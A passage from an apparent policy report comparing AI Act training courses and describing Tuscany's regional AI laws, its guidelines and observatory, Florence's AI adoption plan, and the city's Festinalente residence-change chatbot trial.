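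EIPA has the stronger teaching on the AI Act itself. The speakers in its *AI Risk Management in the EU* include an official from the EU AI Office and the chair of the European committee that writes technical standards for AI. The course timetable has no session on sandboxes. Someone who doesn't yet know the Act well could follow the live stream first and then go to Florence. If the CDS drops its sandbox session, EIPA would become the better choice for someone taking only one course.

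Courses in Brussels cost more than the CDS's, even counting a hotel room near the CDS at its negotiated rate of €80 a night. The think tank GGI charges €2,100 for five days in June 2027, according to its *AI Global Governance*. Participants visit the EU AI Office and the Council and finish with a group exercise, but the course ends less than two months before the sandbox deadline. CERIS charged €3,000 for two days in July 2026, according to its *AI for Policymakers*.

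### What participants learn

There is very little evidence about the results of the Florence AI courses. No test scores, follow-up surveys or independent evaluations seem to be public, and neither do enrolment figures for the two short courses. A certificate of attendance is evidence to an employer only that the holder attended. The EUI had trained 28,000 professionals by January 2026, more than half of them from national administrations, but that total covers every subject and counts only attendance.

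The testimonials are even less helpful than they look. Three appear with the STG's "AI and Governance" course, but the EUI's *Executive Education 2025 Catalogue* attributes all three to other courses, on digital finance, electricity regulation and competition law. People on the Global Executive Master praise that degree, but two of them were describing their first few days. The STG also publishes stories about its master's graduates. In one, the EUI's *Master in Transnational Governance* describes alumni who went on to the United Nations Development Programme and the consultancy Deloitte and work together on climate and sustainability. This is evidence that graduates find good jobs, but not that they find them in AI governance.

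An employer paying for the course could get better evidence at fairly low cost. It could ask the organisers for an introduction to two or three regulators who attended in 2026, then ask those regulators what they have done differently since. It could also have its official draft a sandbox testing plan before the course and revise it afterwards.

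## Putting AI rules into practice in Tuscany and the city of Florence

Tuscany has two laws and a set of guidelines on AI, and the city of Florence has a plan for using AI in its own offices. As of December 2026, much of this has not been put into practice. The newer law creates no duties for people who build or use AI and provides no new funding. The observatory that should monitor it doesn't seem to have any members yet. The city is testing a chatbot but has published no results.

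### Regional Law 57/2024

Tuscany's first rules on AI are part of Law 57/2024, a general law on digital innovation that took effect on 2 January 2025. Article 8 deals entirely with AI, and Article 25 provides for regulatory sandboxes of the kind the AI Act describes, according to *The Tuscan artificial intelligence law* (2026), a commentary by the company noze. Article 24 provides for a regional competence centre. The law uses the AI Act's definition of AI, so companies do not have to work with a second, regional one. Garofalo (2026), a doctoral researcher in constitutional law at the University of Milan, describes the law as part of a multi-level system alongside EU and national rules.

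The competence centre should bring together Tuscany's universities and the local institutes of the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's main public research body. Its tasks include research, scientific advice on training and the evaluation of AI trials. Tuscany already has a regional centre for big data and AI that brings together the same kinds of institution, so the new one may grow out of it. Legislators were evidently unsure when the new centre would be ready, since a transitional article in the 2026 law lets the Region write its AI strategy and guidelines without it until it exists. The law refers to Tuscan universities in general and does not mention the EUI, which may therefore need a separate agreement to take part.

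Article 25 gives the Region a legal basis for a sandbox, but none seems to have opened under it. There is no public information on how a company would apply or who would supervise the test. It is also unclear how a Tuscan sandbox would connect to the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, which national law designates as Italy's AI authorities. The CybeRights note describes that link as essential.

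### The guidelines of February 2026

The Region began with two drafts, which *Linee Guida IA primo approccio al corretto utilizzo dei sistemi* (Caldini, 2025) presented in September 2025. The first, then open for public consultation, was for regional departments and other bodies that want to adopt AI, and it used example cases from important sectors. The second was for the Region's own employees and covered the correct use of AI tools in their daily work.

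On 2 February 2026 the regional government's Resolution 60 approved guidelines for adopting AI in Tuscany. Judging by their subject, they are the final version of the first draft. It is unclear whether the Region also adopted the rules for its staff.

The guidelines will probably need revision soon, because Law 15/2026 adds an article on preparing future guidelines to the 2024 law. The Region must work with universities and other interested parties, consult local authorities and follow the observatory's directions. The guidelines must also fit a new charter of digital rights and help small companies adopt AI responsibly, and they can include simplified parts for residents. They remain guidance, with no penalty for ignoring them.

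### What Regional Law 15/2026 sets up

The Regional Council passed the second law on 21 July 2026, with the centre-left parties and the Five Star Movement in favour and Brothers of Italy and Forza Italia against (Mennillo, 2026, *Legge sull'Intelligenza artificiale, la discussione in consiglio regionale e i commenti*). Gianni Lorenzetti, who chaired one of the two committees that examined the bill, told the Council that the committees had held hearings with universities. The University of Florence's lawyers may have had some influence at those hearings, but no published source attributes any part of the law to them.

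Regional president Eugenio Giani promulgated the law on 29 July, and it should have taken effect on 15 August. The most detailed public account of its contents is the Consiglio regionale della Toscana's *Parere referente congiunto Proposta di legge n. 13* (2026), the text that the committees approved a week before the vote. noze's description of the published law matches that text on the number of articles, the charter, the observatory and the limits on duties and money. The Council may have changed smaller details, so the Region's Official Bulletin of 31 July is the source for the exact wording.

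The regional government must periodically write an AI strategy. It must cover how the Region will organise its own use of AI, what training it will support, which sandbox experiments it will promote and how much money will go to universities and research centres for work in the competence centre. The government must first give local authorities a say. A Council committee then has 30 days to give an opinion, after which the government can go ahead without one. The committee text sets no date for the first strategy.

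The charter of digital rights will list people's rights when they deal with AI systems. They should be told clearly and in advance that a system is in use, and get an understandable explanation of its logic. No administrative decision about them should be fully automated. They can also complain and ask for a review, and their personal data must be protected.

The right to complain and get a review applies only where existing law already provides for it. noze also points out that EU rules on AI transparency and automated decisions already require much of the rest. The charter adds very little to people's rights, but it could still be useful for telling people about them, because few people read EU regulations and the Region must translate the charter into the main languages spoken in Tuscany.

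The observatory is a board of 20 members, plus one for each of the main trade union confederations. Six are experts chosen by the Regional Council, four are regional employees and four represent local government, including one for the Metropolitan City of Florence. The others come from research, consumer groups, technology companies, healthcare and the regional communications committee. Members receive no pay or expenses.

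The observatory proposes the charter, gives directions for the guidelines and monitors how the Region carries out the law. It also receives complaints from the public. It can make recommendations, or refer a person to the competent authority and follow what happens, but it can't order anyone to change or switch off a system. It writes its own rules for choosing which complaints to examine. Some selection is reasonable for an unpaid board, but it means that a complaint isn't guaranteed to be examined.

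No appointments to the observatory are known as of December 2026, and the law sets no deadline for them. This matters most for the charter, because only the observatory can propose it and the regional government must approve it by about 15 August 2027, twelve months after the law took effect. The strategy and guidelines can go ahead in the meantime. The subject still has political attention, as the Regional Council held a conference on 4 December on AI as a means of economic and social growth, according to intoscana's *Toscana 2050* (2026).

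The annual report may turn out to be the most useful part of the law. The regional government must send the Council a first report within a year of the law taking effect, and another by the end of each following year. Each report must include an overview of the AI systems that the Region, its dependent bodies and the regional health service use or are testing. For each system, it should give the purpose, the risk level under the AI Act, any impact assessment and the form of human oversight. The report must also describe the sandbox experiments, the effects of AI on jobs and any problems in applying the law.

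Such an inventory would let researchers and journalists ask specific questions about individual systems. But it will depend on replies from public bodies, and the committee text has no penalty for not replying, so a department with an embarrassing system could stay out of the report by ignoring the request. The Council could reduce this problem by asking the government to list the bodies that did not reply.

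### What the law can't do

Under Article 1, the Region will apply the law without creating new obligations for those who build or use AI systems. Article 15 rules out any new cost to the regional budget, so the strategy can promise universities money only from existing funds or from national and European projects. Digital help centres, where residents can get help with online services, do face a little pressure, because they will have to respect a service charter to receive regional contributions.

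This caution is legally sensible because companies already have to follow the AI Act and Italy's national AI law, set out in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). A third set of duties would add costs and might exceed the Region's powers. The lack of money is harder to defend, since training, a complaints service and an inventory of AI systems all take staff time, which the law requires existing offices to provide.

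The Italian government had until 29 September 2026 to challenge the law before the Constitutional Court. No challenge has been found, but neither has official confirmation that none was filed by the deadline. noze argues that the government has less to object to in a law that places no obligations on private parties. A challenge was still a real risk, since in 2024 the Court struck down a Puglia rule on video surveillance in care facilities.

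Sources also disagree on whether the law applies to municipalities automatically. noze counts local authorities among the bodies the law covers and thinks that only other users of the Region's digital services must first sign an agreement. The committee text, however, deals with both groups in a single sentence and applies the law to them once they have signed an agreement within the regional telematic network, the Region's framework for digital cooperation. Unless the Council changed this passage in the final week, the city of Florence comes under the law only if it signs such an agreement, and none is public.

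Giani said on 23 November 2026 that Tuscany was the first Italian region with a law on AI, according to Met's *Giani*, a press release from the Region. This is wrong if he meant Law 15/2026, because Calabria's law, Regione Calabria's *Disposizioni concernenti l'impiego di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale in ambito regionale* (2026), dates from 2 February, and Sardinia's from 12 March. The claim is more plausible if he meant the 2024 law, but that law is about digital innovation generally and has only one article on AI.

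On the day it passed Law 15/2026, the Council also asked the regional government to prepare rules on data centres. In a second motion, which Mennillo reports was unanimous, it supported a "CERN for AI", a proposed European public research centre, and asked the government to examine whether Tuscany could host part of it. Such a site would bring far more researchers and money than anything in the law, but Tuscany could not make that decision itself.

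### The city's AI Adoption Plan

The Comune di Firenze's *Piano per l'adozione dell'Intelligenza Artificiale 2026–2028*, a short public summary of the approved plan, describes four areas of use:

- **Office work.** AI systems will sort and classify incoming documents and certified email, and will draft texts. The relevant offices keep control of the sorting, and the responsible officials must check and approve every draft.
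- **Decisions.** Algorithms will analyse large amounts of data to help the city plan. They will work with a digital twin, a computer model of the city that can simulate the effects of a decision on traffic, for example. Parks and tax evasion are other possible subjects.
- **Answers to the public.** Multilingual chatbots will reply to residents, businesses and tourists at any hour, through services such as the city's contact centre.
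- **Cybersecurity.** The city will try out a system that watches network traffic for phishing, unusual behaviour and more advanced attacks.

The second area deserves the closest attention because a clumsy draft letter takes an official only a few minutes to fix, but a model that wrongly links a household to tax evasion could lead to an investigation. The Dutch benefits system that Innerarity cites was a failure of this kind. The summary commits the administration to specific human checks for documents and drafts, but its only statement about predictions is that AI will support the administration's decisions. It doesn't cover how an official would notice a bad prediction or how a resident could contest one.

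Training is a large part of the plan. The city intends to train about 4,000 staff, including managers, in stages and to offer digital literacy programmes to residents. A steering committee is due to oversee the work. The summary lists no committee members, trainers or dates, so it is hard to know how much has happened. There is also no indication that the EUI or the University of Florence will teach any of the courses, though both already train public officials and either would be an obvious partner.

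### The residence-change chatbot

The plan's most concrete product so far is Festinalente, a chatbot already being tested and named after a Latin motto meaning "make haste slowly". Specialised city staff trained it to give people initial information about registering a change of residence. Nothing in the city's description suggests that it processes or decides applications.

The Comune di Firenze mentions 13 languages for its planned chatbots as a group, while other accounts give a different number. Festinalente may therefore well support fewer than 13 during the trial, and newcomers who don't speak Italian would have to try it to find out whether it supports their language.

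The AI Act's transparency duty for chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026. It falls on the provider, which could be the city if it had the chatbot developed and runs it under its own name. Festinalente is probably not a high-risk system as long as it only gives information. The city would have to reconsider this if the chatbot started to assess whether people qualify for a service. Data protection law also applies whenever someone types in personal details, such as an address or their children's names.

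The regional rules have less effect. The February guidelines can help the city but don't bind it, and Law 15/2026 probably doesn't apply without a signed agreement. The annual report's inventory covers the Region's own bodies and the health service, so Festinalente doesn't have to be listed even if the city signs. Once the observatory has members, a resident could probably still complain to it, since it is supposed to receive reports about AI and people's rights anywhere in Tuscany.

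The city has to check a municipal chatbot's advice on paperwork itself, because the national AI authorities and the data protection authority can supervise from outside but are unlikely to test those answers. The summary does not name an office responsible for this.

Suppose someone moving from Lyon asks which documents to bring, and the chatbot leaves one out. The registry office sends the application back, the applicant loses a few weeks, and nobody connects the delay with the chatbot. Two inexpensive checks could catch such errors. Registry staff could grade a sample of conversations in each language every month, and the city could compare the share of incomplete applications among people who did and didn't use the chatbot.

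The city has published no figures on accuracy, use, waiting times or satisfaction. The stated aim is to shorten waits for repetitive requests, so a useful first step would be to publish the number of such requests at the counters before and after the trial. Until the city releases such data, other cities can learn from how Florence planned the chatbot but cannot tell whether it works.

### Florence in Eurocities

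Florence could also share its experience through Eurocities. The network elected Dario Nardella, then mayor of Florence, as its president in November 2020, and he held the post until 2023. This gave the city a prominent position while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Some member cities worked on AI in those years, including a common format for public registers of algorithms, but Florence doesn't appear to have led any of that work.

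In Eurocities' November 2024 organisation chart, Florence leads work on cohesion policy, the EU funding that supports poorer regions, and Rotterdam leads the digital forum, where cities would naturally discuss AI. No later chart was found, so Florence's current posts are uncertain. Cohesion policy can pay for digital projects, but leading this work gives Florence no special say over what the network tells the EU about AI. Other members would probably be more interested in a detailed account of the Festinalente trial, including its mistakes, than in Florence's former presidency.
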